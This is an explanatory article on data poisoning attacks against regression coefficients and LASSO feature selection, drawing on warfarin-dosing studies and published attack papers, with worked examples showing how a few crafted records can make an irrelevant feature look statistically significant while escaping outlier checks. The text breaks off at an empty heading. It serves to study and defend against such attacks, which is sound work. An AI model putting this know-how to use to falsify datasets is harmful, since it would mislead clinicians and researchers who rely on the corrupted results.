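# Data poisoning of feature importance and regression analyses

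## How regression is used to rank features, and how false records get in

Regression analysis is a family of statistical methods for estimating how an outcome depends on several measured quantities at once. People use it to predict outcomes, such as the dose of a drug a patient will need given her age, weight and genes. They also use it to explain outcomes by estimating which quantities matter, how much, and in which direction. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data behind a model. An attacker who targets the explanation plants false records to make an irrelevant quantity look important, or an important one look irrelevant, so that people reading the results draw the wrong conclusions.

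The data for a regression form a table. Each row is a record, with everything measured for one case: one patient, one house, one customer. One column holds the outcome, and every other column is a feature. A linear model predicts the outcome as a weighted sum,

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d,$$

where the coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the predicted outcome per unit change of feature $j$, with the other features held fixed. The gap between a record's actual outcome and the model's prediction for it is the residual. Least squares, the standard way of fitting such a model, picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.

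### Reading importance off a fitted model

Warfarin, a blood thinner, makes a good example, because the right dose varies a lot between patients and researchers have published many regressions to predict it. *Height, VKORC1 1173, and CYP2C9 Genotypes Determine Warfarin Dose for Pediatric Patients*, a study of children with Kawasaki disease, arrives at this equation for the daily dose in milligrams:

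$$\text{dose} = -0.018 + 0.023 \times \text{height in cm} - 0.653 \times V - 0.46 \times C$$

Here $V$ is 1 for children with the TT form of the gene VKORC1 and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 for children with one variant copy of the gene CYP2C9. The model predicts a dose of 2.51 mg for a child 110 cm tall with neither variant, and 1.86 mg for a child of the same height with only the TT form.

The signs of the coefficients show that taller children need a higher dose and children with either variant need a lower one. Their sizes can be misleading. Height has by far the smallest coefficient of the three, yet it accounts for 61.2% of the variation in dose, compared with 7.9% for VKORC1 and 4.3% for CYP2C9. Its coefficient is small only because height is measured in centimetres. If height were measured in metres, the coefficient would be 2.3 and the predictions would be the same.

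So analysts standardise each coefficient by multiplying it by the standard deviation of its feature, which gives the change in the outcome for a typical-sized change in the feature. Full standardisation also divides by the standard deviation of the outcome, but that rescales every coefficient equally and doesn't change the ranking. The table gives these standardised coefficients for some of the features in a warfarin regression on adults, taken from *Pathway analysis of genome-wide data improves warfarin dose prediction*. For a yes/no feature that holds for a share $q$ of patients, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

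| Feature | Raw coefficient | Standard deviation | Coefficient × standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKORC1, GG form | 3.821 | 0.49 | 1.88 | 0.0000000000003 |
| Age (years) | −0.0407 | 15.7 | −0.64 | 0.00006 |
| CYP2C9 variant | −1.330 | 0.45 | −0.60 | 0.0002 |
| Weight (pounds) | 0.0109 | 45.3 | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| Takes losartan | −0.420 | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.41 |

Losartan, a blood-pressure drug, has a raw coefficient nearly forty times that of weight. After standardising, weight matters about four times as much.

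The last column is for judging whether a coefficient could be a fluke. Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary across fresh samples of patients. The t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error. For the children, it is roughly 7.7 for height, −3.5 for VKORC1 and −2.5 for CYP2C9. The p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least that far from zero if the true coefficient were zero and the model's other assumptions held. Analysts conventionally call a feature "significant" when its p-value is below 0.05, which in a large sample means a t-statistic beyond about ±2. A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, and with enough records a trivially small coefficient becomes significant.

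According to the review *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, developers of dosing equations test every candidate variable for an association with dose and carry forward those that pass the 0.05 significance threshold. Some pass narrowly. In *Pharmacogenetic-Guided Algorithm to Improve Daily Dose of Warfarin in Elder Han-Chinese Population*, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) enters with a coefficient of −0.137, a t-statistic of −2.2 and a p-value of 0.027. If the coefficient had been −0.12 with the same standard error, the p-value would have been about 0.05.

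When there are hundreds or thousands of features, analysts often use the fitting method to select among them. LASSO minimises the mean squared residual plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$. Because the penalty per unit of coefficient is constant, a feature gets a coefficient of exactly zero if moving it away from zero would improve the fit by less than $\lambda$ per unit. The analyst treats the features with nonzero coefficients as the ones that matter. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them but rarely to zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) points out that with any of these methods, an analyst who wants exactly $k$ features can keep those with the $k$ largest coefficients in absolute value.

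### Attacks on predictions and attacks on interpretation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records.

Most work on poisoning regression has studied attacks that aim to make the model's predictions wrong. The attacker measures success by how far the mean squared error rises, according to the survey of earlier attacks in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026). In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned a warfarin dosing model, changing the predicted dose for three quarters of patients by an average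 of 93%.

An attack on interpretation tries to change the regression coefficients. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) formulates this as choosing a false record to minimise $|\hat\beta_i|$, so that readers think feature $i$ is irrelevant, or to maximise it, so that they think the feature is important. In a harder version, the attacker also tries to keep all the other coefficients as close as possible to their original values.

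The NIST taxonomy has no separate class for attacks on a model's interpretation. It sorts attacks on predictive models mainly into availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises. Integrity violations come closest, since they include forcing a system to fail at its intended purpose. But the definition also includes producing the predictions the adversary wants, and someone attacking an interpretation may not care about the predictions.

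The distinction matters because poisoning is usually noticed through a fall in accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues write that monitoring standard performance metrics usually exposes attacks that degrade a whole model. An attack on interpretation can succeed with a much smaller fall in accuracy, the size of which can be calculated with simple algebra.

Suppose a least-squares model is fitted to clean data, with every feature and the outcome standardised, and poisoning then shifts one coefficient by $\delta$ without changing the others. The mean squared error on the clean records rises by exactly $\delta^2$, because the original residuals have zero correlation with every feature and so the cross term in the error is zero. The model's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, falls by the same amount.

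How large must $\delta$ be to make an irrelevant feature look significant? If the feature is uncorrelated with the others, its standard error with $n$ records is about $\sqrt{(1-R^2)/n}$. To reach a t-statistic of $t$, the attacker therefore gives up about

$$\frac{t^2 (1-R^2)}{n}$$

of $R^2$. Take 1,000 records and a model that explains half the variation. A t-statistic of 3, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003, costs 0.0045. The $R^2$ drops from 0.500 to a little under 0.496, and nobody would look twice at that. With 10,000 records the cost is ten times smaller. (In practice it runs somewhat higher, because poisoning records that the model fits badly also inflate the standard error.)

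Correlated features make the attack even easier. Moving an amount $\delta$ of standardised coefficient from one feature to another, when the two have correlation $r$, adds only $2\delta^2(1-r)$ to the standardised mean squared error. At $r = 0.95$, a shift of 0.3 adds 0.009. In the study of children, the candidate features included age, height, weight and body surface area, which all increase as a child grows, and the procedure kept only height. If it had kept only weight, the model might well have predicted nearly as accurately, but the paper would have had a different title.

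Larger distortions of a feature's importance reduce the model's fit more. Pushing an irrelevant, uncorrelated feature to a standardised coefficient of 0.5 lowers $R^2$ by 0.25, which any competent analyst would notice, at least if she had clean data to compare against. The attacks that reduce the fit only slightly are those that move a feature across a threshold or swap it with a near-substitute.

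### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Papers in this field describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may want to promote a feature, suppress one, or flip the sign of a coefficient so that a harmful exposure looks protective. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) describe a drug company that wants to promote an irrelevant feature, making it look like a contributor to a disease, so that it can advertise a medicine. They define the attacker's goals by which features end up with non-zero coefficients. Adding a feature means that one absent from the true model appears in the fitted model, and removing is the reverse. They call either of these "feature flipping", which doesn't refer to the sign of a coefficient. An attacker may also want only to scramble the ranking, without targeting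 a particular feature, as Xiao and colleagues did to LASSO in a malware detector with under 5% of records poisoned.

An attacker may know everything about the target system or almost nothing. In what Vassilev and colleagues call a white-box attack, the adversary knows the data, the model and its settings. Few real attackers know that much, and researchers study this case mainly because it shows the worst that can happen. An attacker who can't see the target's data may instead collect surrogate data, meaning records from the same source, and test the attack on them. Papers use different names for these levels of knowledge. Jagielski and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has surrogate data and knows both the feature set and the learning algorithm. In the NIST taxonomy, that attacker is gray-box, and a black-box attacker has little beyond the ability to query the model.

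Deng and colleagues list three ways an attacker can tamper with a dataset: adding records, removing them, or replacing some with others. The NIST definition quoted above mentions only inserting and modifying, so it leaves out removal, which takes the least forgery. A clinic that withholds its unfavourable cases fabricates nothing, and every record it submits will pass an audit. An attacker may also control only part of each record. For example, a study participant might invent her answers to a questionnaire while a laboratory measures the outcome.

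Any analysis of an attack also needs a budget, which limits both the number of false records and how extreme their values may be. Deng and colleagues explain that limiting the number isn't enough, because a single record with unbounded values can have an unlimited effect on the fit. Li and colleagues therefore limit the length of the vector formed by a false record's features and outcome. Jagielski and colleagues keep every value inside the range of the training data, and note that earlier work rarely let the attacker control more than 20% of the records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think larger shares are realistic when the data come from sensors, because many devices come from the same few suppliers and have the same security holes, so compromising more of them takes little extra effort.

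### Where false records come in

Modern datasets are mostly assembled from other people's contributions, so an attacker can usually submit false records as a contributor instead of breaking into the database.

False records can most obviously get in through pooled data. When several hospitals merge their records for a joint analysis, each one controls its own share, and Deng and colleagues stress that an attacker needs to corrupt only one of many sources. A firm that buys data relies on the vendor and on everyone who supplied the vendor. Jagielski and colleagues describe a medical case in which treatment models learn from measurements sent in by patients' own devices, and someone who controls a few of those devices submits fake readings. Anyone who can fill in the form can answer an online survey that pays a small amount, more than once if the checks are weak.

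False records can also enter through user feedback. Xiao and colleagues describe a shared spam filter that retrains on emails its users have labelled, so anyone with an account can supply part of its training data. Similarly, anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to data scraped from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

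They also caution that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, and the incidents they describe all involved systems that kept updating on data from users. By contrast, an analyst usually fits a regression for a journal article once, on a fixed dataset, so an attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, but no later honest data will dilute the false records.

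### Why a poisoning record is not just another outlier

Large datasets contain wrong records, such as a height typed in inches in a column of centimetres, or two patients merged into one. Statisticians have long had methods for handling these errors, but the same methods may not work against records that an attacker has falsified on purpose.

Honest errors fall haphazardly, and so they mostly cancel. A hundred errors of equal size and random direction have a net pull on a coefficient of about ten such errors, because random pulls add up like the square root of their number. A hundred poisoning records that all push the same way have the pull of a hundred. Haphazard errors in a feature also tend to blur its relation to the outcome, which drags its coefficient towards zero, so they hide effects more often than they invent them. (Some honest errors do push one way, such as those from a badly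 calibrated scale at one hospital. But nobody picked the direction with the conclusion in mind.)

The attacker also has a reason to make false records inconspicuous, because an analyst who notices them may throw the whole dataset away. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore argue that it is often better for the attacker to plant more records with smaller distortions in each. Methods built for random outliers flag records that stand apart from the rest or that the model fits badly. Jagielski and colleagues found that two standard methods of this kind did poorly against false records drawn to have the same averages and the same correlations between features as the real ones.

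## How one added record moves a least-squares coefficient

The smallest attack adds a single record. For least squares, an exact formula gives that record's effect on every coefficient, so an attacker who has the clean data can calculate the result in advance. Riddell (1975), in *Recursive Estimation Algorithms for Economic Research*, credits Carl Gauss with the formulas for adding one observation to a least-squares fit. Riddell also mentions their use in spacecraft navigation, where on-board computers had too little storage to keep all the old data and fit again.

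### Deriving the update formula

Write $X$ for the table of clean feature values, with one row per record, and $y$ for the column of outcomes. The matrix $X'X$ then holds each feature's sum of squares on its diagonal and the sums of products of pairs of features everywhere else. The clean coefficients $b_0$ solve

$$X'X\,b_0 = X'y.$$

A new record with features $x_0$ and outcome $y_0$ adds $x_0x_0'$ to the matrix on the left and $x_0y_0$ to the right-hand side. The new coefficients $b$ therefore solve

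$$(X'X + x_0x_0')\,b = X'y + x_0y_0.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $A$ for the inverse of $X'X$, gives

$$b - b_0 = A x_0\,(y_0 - x_0'b).$$

This isn't finished, because the bracket is the record's residual under the *new* model and so contains the unknown $b$. But multiplying both sides by $x_0'$ shows that the new residual is just the old one, $y_0 - x_0'b_0$, divided by $1 + x_0'Ax_0$. Substituting that in:

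$$b - b_0 = \frac{A x_0\,(y_0 - x_0'b_0)}{1 + x_0'A x_0}$$

The vector $Ax_0$ sets the direction of the change, meaning how the shift divides among the coefficients. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $Ax_0$ is proportional to $x_0$. Each coefficient then moves in proportion to the record's value for that feature, so a value of zero leaves the coefficient unchanged.

The bracketed term $y_0 - x_0'b_0$ is the added record's residual under the clean model, or its surprise. Doubling the surprise doubles the shift in the coefficients. A record that sits exactly on the clean prediction changes no coefficient, however extreme its feature values are.

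The denominator reduces the shift. The quantity $x_0'Ax_0$ measures the record's leverage, which is how far its feature values lie from the bulk of the data. High leverage lengthens $Ax_0$, which increases the shift, but it also moves the fit closer to the record, which shrinks the prediction error that drives the shift.

Statisticians usually encounter the version of this formula for deleting a record. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives that version to check how stable a result is without refitting the model once per record. It defines leverage for a record already in the data, which in the notation above is $x_0'Ax_0/(1+x_0'Ax_0)$. This leverage always lies between 0 and 1, and its average over all records is the number of coefficients divided by the number of records.

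### A worked example with 100 records

Suppose a regression without an intercept uses 100 clean records and two uncorrelated features, each scaled so that its squares average 1. Then $X'X$ is 100 times the identity matrix, and $A$ is 0.01 times the identity. Suppose also that the clean coefficients are 2 and 0, so the second feature is irrelevant, and that the estimated standard deviation of the noise is 1. Each coefficient then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$, and the t-statistics are 20 and 0.

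Now add one record with $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 5$ and $y = 10$. The clean model predicts $2 \times 0 + 0 \times 5 = 0$ for it, so the surprise is 10. The direction $Ax_0$ is $(0, 0.05)$, and the denominator is $1 + 25/100 = 1.25$. The change is

$$\frac{(0,\ 0.05) \times 10}{1.25} = (0,\ 0.40).$$

The second coefficient goes from 0 to 0.40 and the first stays at exactly 2.

When the features are uncorrelated, the 0.40 is a weighted average of two slopes. The poisoning record alone gives a slope of $10/5 = 2$ for the second feature, and the clean records give 0. Least squares weights each slope by the second feature's sum of squares, which is 25 for the new record and 100 for the clean ones, so the coefficient is $(25 \times 2 + 100 \times 0)/125 = 0.40$.

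The averaging also explains the damping. If the outcome stays at 10 and the record moves further out, the coefficient is 0.50 at $x_2 = 10$ but falls back to 0.40 at $x_2 = 20$, because the record then has four times the weight of all the clean data but the slope it implies is only 0.5.

### Why the standard error rises too

An added record can make a coefficient larger without making it statistically significant, because significance also depends on the standard error. The standard error is the estimated noise standard deviation times the square root of the coefficient's diagonal entry in the inverse matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹, and the added record changes both factors.

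The second feature's sum of squares has grown from 100 to 125, so its diagonal entry in the inverse matrix falls from 0.01 to 0.008. If nothing else changed, the standard error would fall from 0.100 to 0.089.

The estimated noise gets bigger, though, because the model now fits everything a little worse. Riddell gives the update for the sum of squared residuals, which rises by the squared surprise divided by the same denominator as before:

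$$\frac{10^2}{1.25} = 80$$

The poisoning record's squared residual accounts for 64 of this 80, because the new model predicts 2 for it and its outcome is 10. The other 16 comes from the clean records, which the original model fit as well as it could and the new model fits with a wrong second coefficient.

The clean data had 98 degrees of freedom (100 records minus two coefficients) and an estimated noise variance of 1, so the sum of squared residuals was 98. Adding the record raises the sum to 178 and the degrees of freedom to 99, so the estimated noise standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{178/99} \approx 1.34$. The standard error is then $1.34 \times \sqrt{0.008} \approx 0.12$, and the t-statistic is $0.40/0.12 \approx 3.3$, with a p-value of about 0.001. A single record has therefore moved a feature with no relation to the outcome well past the conventional threshold for significance. The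 first feature's t-statistic drops from 20 to about 15, which would not look alarming.

The same arithmetic gives the results for some other records. The first coefficient stays at 2 in every row.

| Added records $(x_1, x_2, y)$ | Second coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| One: (0, 5, 10) | 0.40 | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| One: (0, 5, 20) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 4.4 |
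| One: (0, 2, 25) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| One: (0, 20, 10) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.2 |
| Ten: (0, 2, 2) | 0.29 | 0.09 | 3.1 |

Doubling the outcome from 10 to 20 doubles the coefficient but raises the t-statistic only from 3.3 to 4.4, because most of the extra deviation goes into the noise estimate. As the outcome grows without limit, the t-statistic of a single record in this example approaches $\sqrt{99 \times x_2^2/100}$, which is about 5.0 for $x_2 = 5$ and 1.99 for $x_2 = 2$. An attacker restricted to feature values within two standard deviations can therefore barely reach significance with one record, however large the outcome. For example, the record (0, 2, 25) produces a larger coefficient than (0, 5, 10) but does not reach significance.

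Adding the record (0, 20, 10) gives the same coefficient as adding (0, 5, 10), but with less than half the standard error, because the fit moves so far towards the record that its final residual is only 2. An analyst looking for large residuals would see nothing unusual about it.

Reichel (2025), in *Statistically Significant Linear Regression Coefficients Solely Driven By Outliers In Finite-sample Inference*, ran a similar simulation with a more extreme record. The clean data were 100 random pairs with no true relationship, and their fitted slope was −0.052 with a standard error of 0.107. Adding one outlier raised the slope to 1.62 and the $R^2$ from 0.002 to 0.476. Working backwards from these two fits with the update formulas puts the outlier about 10 units from the mean of a feature whose standard deviation is about 0.9, with an outcome about 30 above the clean prediction, so it would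 be obvious on a plot.

In the simulation, the slope became falsely significant because it rose by a much larger percentage than its standard error, which rose by 60%, to 0.171. Reichel's introduction instead attributes false significance to underestimated standard errors.

### Ten mild records in place of one extreme one

The last row of the table is more worrying because its record, (0, 2, 2), is harder to spot as an outlier. It is two standard deviations out on the second feature, and its outcome is ordinary. The record (0, 5, 10) is five standard deviations out on that feature and more than four on the outcome, which has a standard deviation of about 2.2.

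Each of the ten added records implies a slope of 1 and has a weight of 4. Their total weight is 40 and the clean data's is 100, so the second coefficient becomes $40/140 \approx 0.29$. Each added record has a residual of about 1.43, which is not unusual when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sum of squared residuals rises from 98 to about 126.6, on 108 degrees of freedom. That gives an estimated noise standard deviation of 1.08, a standard error of 0.091 and a t-statistic of 3.1.

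Their leverage is unremarkable as well. After the attack, each mild record has a leverage of 0.029 when the average is 0.018. The single extreme record had 0.20, ten times the average. The price is that the attacker now has to plant ten records, about 9% of the final dataset. (Whether outlier checks would catch either version depends on the check, and whether LASSO would pick up the second feature depends on its penalty.)

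Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can replace any strong poisoning record with $K$ copies of it, each divided by $\sqrt{K}$, and get identical coefficients. This works because the coefficients depend only on sums of products of the records' values, and $K$ products that are each $K$ times smaller add up to the original. In the example, ten copies of (0, 1.58, 3.16) raise the second coefficient to 0.40, just as (0, 5, 10) did. The t-statistic rises slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5, because the same squared residuals are spread over more records, which lowers the noise estimate.

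In practice, the trick needs one adjustment because most regressions have an intercept. The intercept works like a feature whose value is 1 in every record, and the attacker can't shrink that value. Ten copies on the same side of the data therefore raise the intercept and leave the coefficient at about 0.37. The attacker can fix this by flipping the signs of all the values in half of the copies. A record and its mirror image have the same effect on the slopes, and their effects on the intercept cancel, so the coefficient is 0.40 again.

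### The best single record under a size limit

So far the records have been picked by hand. Li and colleagues asked which record of length at most $\eta$ moves coefficient $i$ furthest. For a downward move, the problem is

$$\min_{\|(x_0,\,y_0)\| \le \eta} \hat\beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \|\hat y - \hat X\beta\|^2$$

Here $\hat X$ and $\hat y$ are the data with the poisoning record included. This is a two-level problem because the attacker's optimisation over records contains the analyst's optimisation, the least-squares fit. Such problems are hard in general, and earlier work on poisoning regression used gradient descent, which can get stuck. Other research on single records has had different targets. For instance, *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) analyses how moving one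 point changes the error of the fit, rather than the coefficients.

The update formula removes the inner level. Writing $a$ for column $i$ of $A$, the attacker only has to minimise or maximise

$$\frac{a'x_0\,(y_0 - x_0'b_0)}{1 + x_0'Ax_0}.$$

The top and bottom of the fraction are both quadratic in the record's values. Li and colleagues rescale the record so that the bottom always equals 1, which turns the length limit into an ellipsoid. Stretching the ellipsoid into a sphere leaves the familiar problem of finding the point on a sphere where a quadratic expression is largest or smallest. The answer is an eigenvector of the expression's matrix, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.

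The top of the fraction is a product of two linear expressions, so this matrix has exactly one positive eigenvalue and one negative one, and all the others are zero. The positive one gives the record that raises the coefficient most, and the negative one gives the record that lowers it most. With $M = (I + \eta^2A)^{-1}$, their result for the change in the coefficient can be written as

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left[-a'Mb_0 \pm \sqrt{a'Ma\,\left(1 + b_0'Mb_0\right)}\,\right].$$

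The calculation requires no search. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so with a few dozen features an ordinary computer finishes almost instantly. Ridge regression requires only a small change to $A$.

An attacker who wants to make a feature look irrelevant should move its coefficient to zero and no further. If the budget is big enough to push a positive coefficient below zero, the best record is smaller than the budget allows. Li, Lai and Cui (2020) add in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Linear Regression*, the conference version of the work, that the same solution covers an attacker who wants to flip the sign by pushing the coefficient past zero.

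In the 100-record example, the hand-picked record (0, 5, 10) has a length of about 11.2 and raises the second coefficient to 0.40. The record of that length that raises it most is about (−5.7, 7.1, 6.4), which brings it to 0.69, with a t-statistic of 4.9. The clean model predicts an outcome of twice $x_1$, so setting $x_1$ to −5.7 lowers the prediction to −11.4, nearly 18 below the record's outcome of 6.4.

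When the features are uncorrelated and their squares average 1, as in the example, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\left[-b_{0,i} \pm \sqrt{1 + \rho + \|b_0\|^2}\,\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\eta^2}{n}.$$

Li and colleagues write this with $\eta^2$ in place of $\rho$, which is correct if every feature column has length 1. For features on the usual standardised scale, the relevant quantity is the squared budget divided by the number of records. With four times as many clean records, an attacker needs to add a record twice as long for the same effect.

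The formula also shows that a large coefficient is much easier to shrink than to enlarge. With a budget of 11.2, the attacker can raise the first coefficient from 2 only to 2.14, but can cut it to 0.75 with the record (10, 0, −5). To raise the coefficient, the record has to lie above the fitted line, which is already steep, so reaching the line uses most of the budget. A record of length 20, about (14.1, 0, −14.1), reduces the coefficient to zero, even though the feature had a t-statistic of 20 in the clean data.

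### Moving one coefficient while holding the others still

The most effective record also changes other coefficients. In the example, it lowers the first coefficient from 2 to 1.44. An analyst who knows roughly what that coefficient should be, perhaps from earlier studies, may notice the change.

Correlation makes the side effects much larger. Suppose the two features in the example have a correlation of 0.95 and nothing else changes. The record (0, 5, 10) now raises the second coefficient to 1.44 and lowers the first to 0.63. The t-statistic is about 7.5 for the irrelevant feature and about 3 for the real one. Because the two features nearly always move together in the clean data, there is very little evidence about which of them drives the outcome. One record in which they differ sharply can therefore determine how the regression divides the effect between them.

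An attacker can move coefficient $i$ alone by making $x_0$ proportional to column $i$ of $X'X$, because the shift in the update formula is proportional to $Ax_0$. Each of the record's other features then has the value that the target feature would predict for it. With a correlation of 0.95, one such record is (4.75, 5, 19.5). Its surprise is again 10, since the clean model predicts 9.5, and it raises the second coefficient to exactly 0.40 without changing the first. Its features also look more natural because they respect the correlation between the two columns. But the record is nearly twice as long as (0, 5, 10) and achieves less than a third of the shift, so an attacker on a tight budget has to compromise between avoiding side effects and moving the target coefficient.

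Li and colleagues formalise the compromise. Their second objective is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(\hat\beta_j - b_{0,j}\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\hat\beta_i^2.$$

The sum penalises any movement of the other coefficients. The attacker shrinks the target coefficient when $\lambda$ is positive and enlarges it when $\lambda$ is negative. The size of $\lambda$ sets how much the other coefficients may move.

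After the same substitution as before, the expression involves fourth powers of the record's values, and there is no eigenvector solution. The paper instead uses Lasserre's method, which replaces the problem with a series of convex problems, each a tighter approximation than the last. The series can in principle be infinitely long, but in the paper's experiments the second or third approximation always gave the exact optimum.

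### The test on Istanbul stock returns

The dataset for these tests has 536 records of returns on the Istanbul Stock Exchange between June 2009 and February 2011, with the returns of seven international indexes as features. Li and colleagues added one designed record and compared the result with the best of 10,000 random records of the same length. They ran four attacks with a single record:

| Target coefficient | Others held still? | Budget | Aim |
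|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | No | 0.2 | Push down |
| Fifth | No | 0.1 | Shrink towards zero |
| Fourth | Yes | 1 | Promote |
| Sixth | Yes | 1 | Suppress |

The aim of the first run is unclear. The journal text describes it as making the coefficient's magnitude large, but the chart's caption cites the minimising objective, and the conference paper by Li and colleagues reports a run with the same target and budget that aims to make the coefficient small. So only one of the four runs on real data clearly promotes a feature. The conference paper also promotes a feature in a test on 20 synthetic records with ten features, where the designed record raised and lowered the fourth coefficient further than the random ones did.

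In both runs that ignored the other coefficients, the designed record moved its target much further than the best random record. Because the closed form is provably optimal, the designed record was certain to move its target further, and the comparison shows only by how much. The attack on the fourth coefficient also shifted the sixth and seventh considerably.

In the runs meant to change one coefficient and hold the others still, the fourth coefficient grew while the rest barely moved, and the sixth went to zero with the rest unchanged. The update formula explains how one coefficient can change alone. With a large enough budget, a record along the right column of $X'X$ can cancel that coefficient exactly, and any further budget is useless. Gradient descent did as well as Lasserre's method up to a budget of about 0.7, then got worse as the budget grew because it tended to settle on records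 that used the whole budget.

These budgets were very generous. The authors give 0.053 as the smallest singular value of the feature table, which is the square root of the sum of the squared components of all 536 records along the direction in which they vary least. A typical record is therefore about $0.053/\sqrt{536} \approx 0.0023$ from zero in that direction, and a poisoning record of length 0.2 is nearly 90 times that. If the returns are fractions, as the small singular value suggests, a record of length 1 could mean all eight stock indexes moving by 35% on the same day.

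Li and colleagues acknowledge that the single record can look like an outlier, and show that 16 copies, each scaled to a quarter of its length, blend in with the real data. Their evidence is pairwise scatter plots, which can miss an unusual combination of three or more variables.

In all of these attacks, the attacker sees the entire dataset. The evidence on real data for single-record attacks comes from one small table, and the results are charts of coefficients without standard errors, t-statistics or p-values. The charts show that a coefficient can move a long way, but not whether an analyst would have called the promoted feature significant. As the 100-record example shows, a big shift doesn't guarantee significance. The length limit also adds up features and outcome as if they shared a unit. That is reasonable for eight series of stock returns, but in a table with height in one column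 and a gene in another, the attacker's best record would depend on whether height was measured in centimetres or metres.

### Changing the whole table a little

Li and colleagues then consider a stronger attacker, who can alter the feature values of every record but not the outcomes. The alteration must have rank one, which means every record shifts along the same direction, though the amount can differ between records. This includes changing one cell, rewriting one record or one feature, and deleting a feature. The budget $\eta$ now limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

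The effect on a coefficient has no upper bound once $\eta$ reaches the smallest singular value of the table. The 100-record example shows why. Both singular values there are 10. The outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise, and

$$2x_1 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose the attacker halves the sum of the two features in every record and leaves their difference alone. To produce the same outcomes, the model has to double the coefficient on the sum:

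$$2(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

With a budget of 5, or about half a standard deviation per record, the irrelevant feature now has a coefficient of 1 and a t-statistic above 6. With a budget of 9, the sum of the two features shrinks to a tenth of its original size, and the coefficients become 11 and 9. With 9.9, they are 101 and 99. The attacker can make the coefficients as large as they like by bringing the budget close enough to 10. At exactly 10, the two features sum to zero in every record, so least squares no longer has a unique solution.

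The easiest direction to attack is generally the one in which the features vary least, because removing that variation takes the smallest change to the data. When features are strongly correlated, they vary very little in that direction, which is why the limit for the whole Istanbul table was only 0.053.

Finding the best rank-one change is harder than finding the best single record. Li and colleagues alternate between solving for the amounts with the direction fixed and solving for the direction with the amounts fixed. They prove that this procedure converges to a critical point, which may not be the global optimum. On the Istanbul data, it lowered the fourth coefficient more than gradient descent did, especially as the budget neared 0.053, where gradient descent became unstable.

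Another test of the attack used data on 1,599 red wines, with 11 chemical measurements as features and a quality score from 3 to 8 as the outcome. The attack targeted the coefficient for density, which was very small in the clean fit, and made it large. The error on the altered training data stayed low, but predictions for unaltered wines became extremely inaccurate.

In the 100-record example, the training error stays low because the altered features can reproduce the old predictions exactly. Every residual and the $R^2$ are the same as before the attack. The damage shows only when someone applies the model to unaltered records with known outcomes. The paper notes that people who use a model for prediction usually don't have those outcomes.

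## How added records make LASSO select irrelevant features

Least squares gives every feature a coefficient, and the analyst then decides which ones are large enough to matter. LASSO selects features during the fit by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. An attacker who wants LASSO to select an irrelevant feature must therefore exceed a definite threshold, which can be derived with basic calculus.

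### When a feature enters the model

Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, writes the LASSO problem as minimising half the sum of squared residuals plus the penalty:

$$\frac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

(Averaging the squared residuals, as in the definition given earlier, only changes the units of $\lambda$.)

Take a feature $j$ whose coefficient is currently zero, and write $x_j$ for its column of values and $r$ for the residuals. Moving the coefficient a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from zero, in the better direction, lowers the first term by about $\varepsilon\,|x_j'r|$ and raises the penalty by $\varepsilon\lambda$. The feature therefore stays out of the model as long as

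$$|x_j'r| = \Big|\sum_i x_{ij}\,r_i\Big| \le \lambda.$$

For features already in the model, the inner product with the residual is exactly at the limit, $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, because their coefficients grow in magnitude until any further increase would add as much to the penalty as it removes from the squared error.

The inner product of a feature with the residuals has one term per record, the record's feature value times its residual. For an irrelevant feature in clean data, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Each poisoning record adds another term, and if the attacker gives all these terms the same sign, they accumulate until LASSO selects the feature.

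### The 100-record example with a penalty

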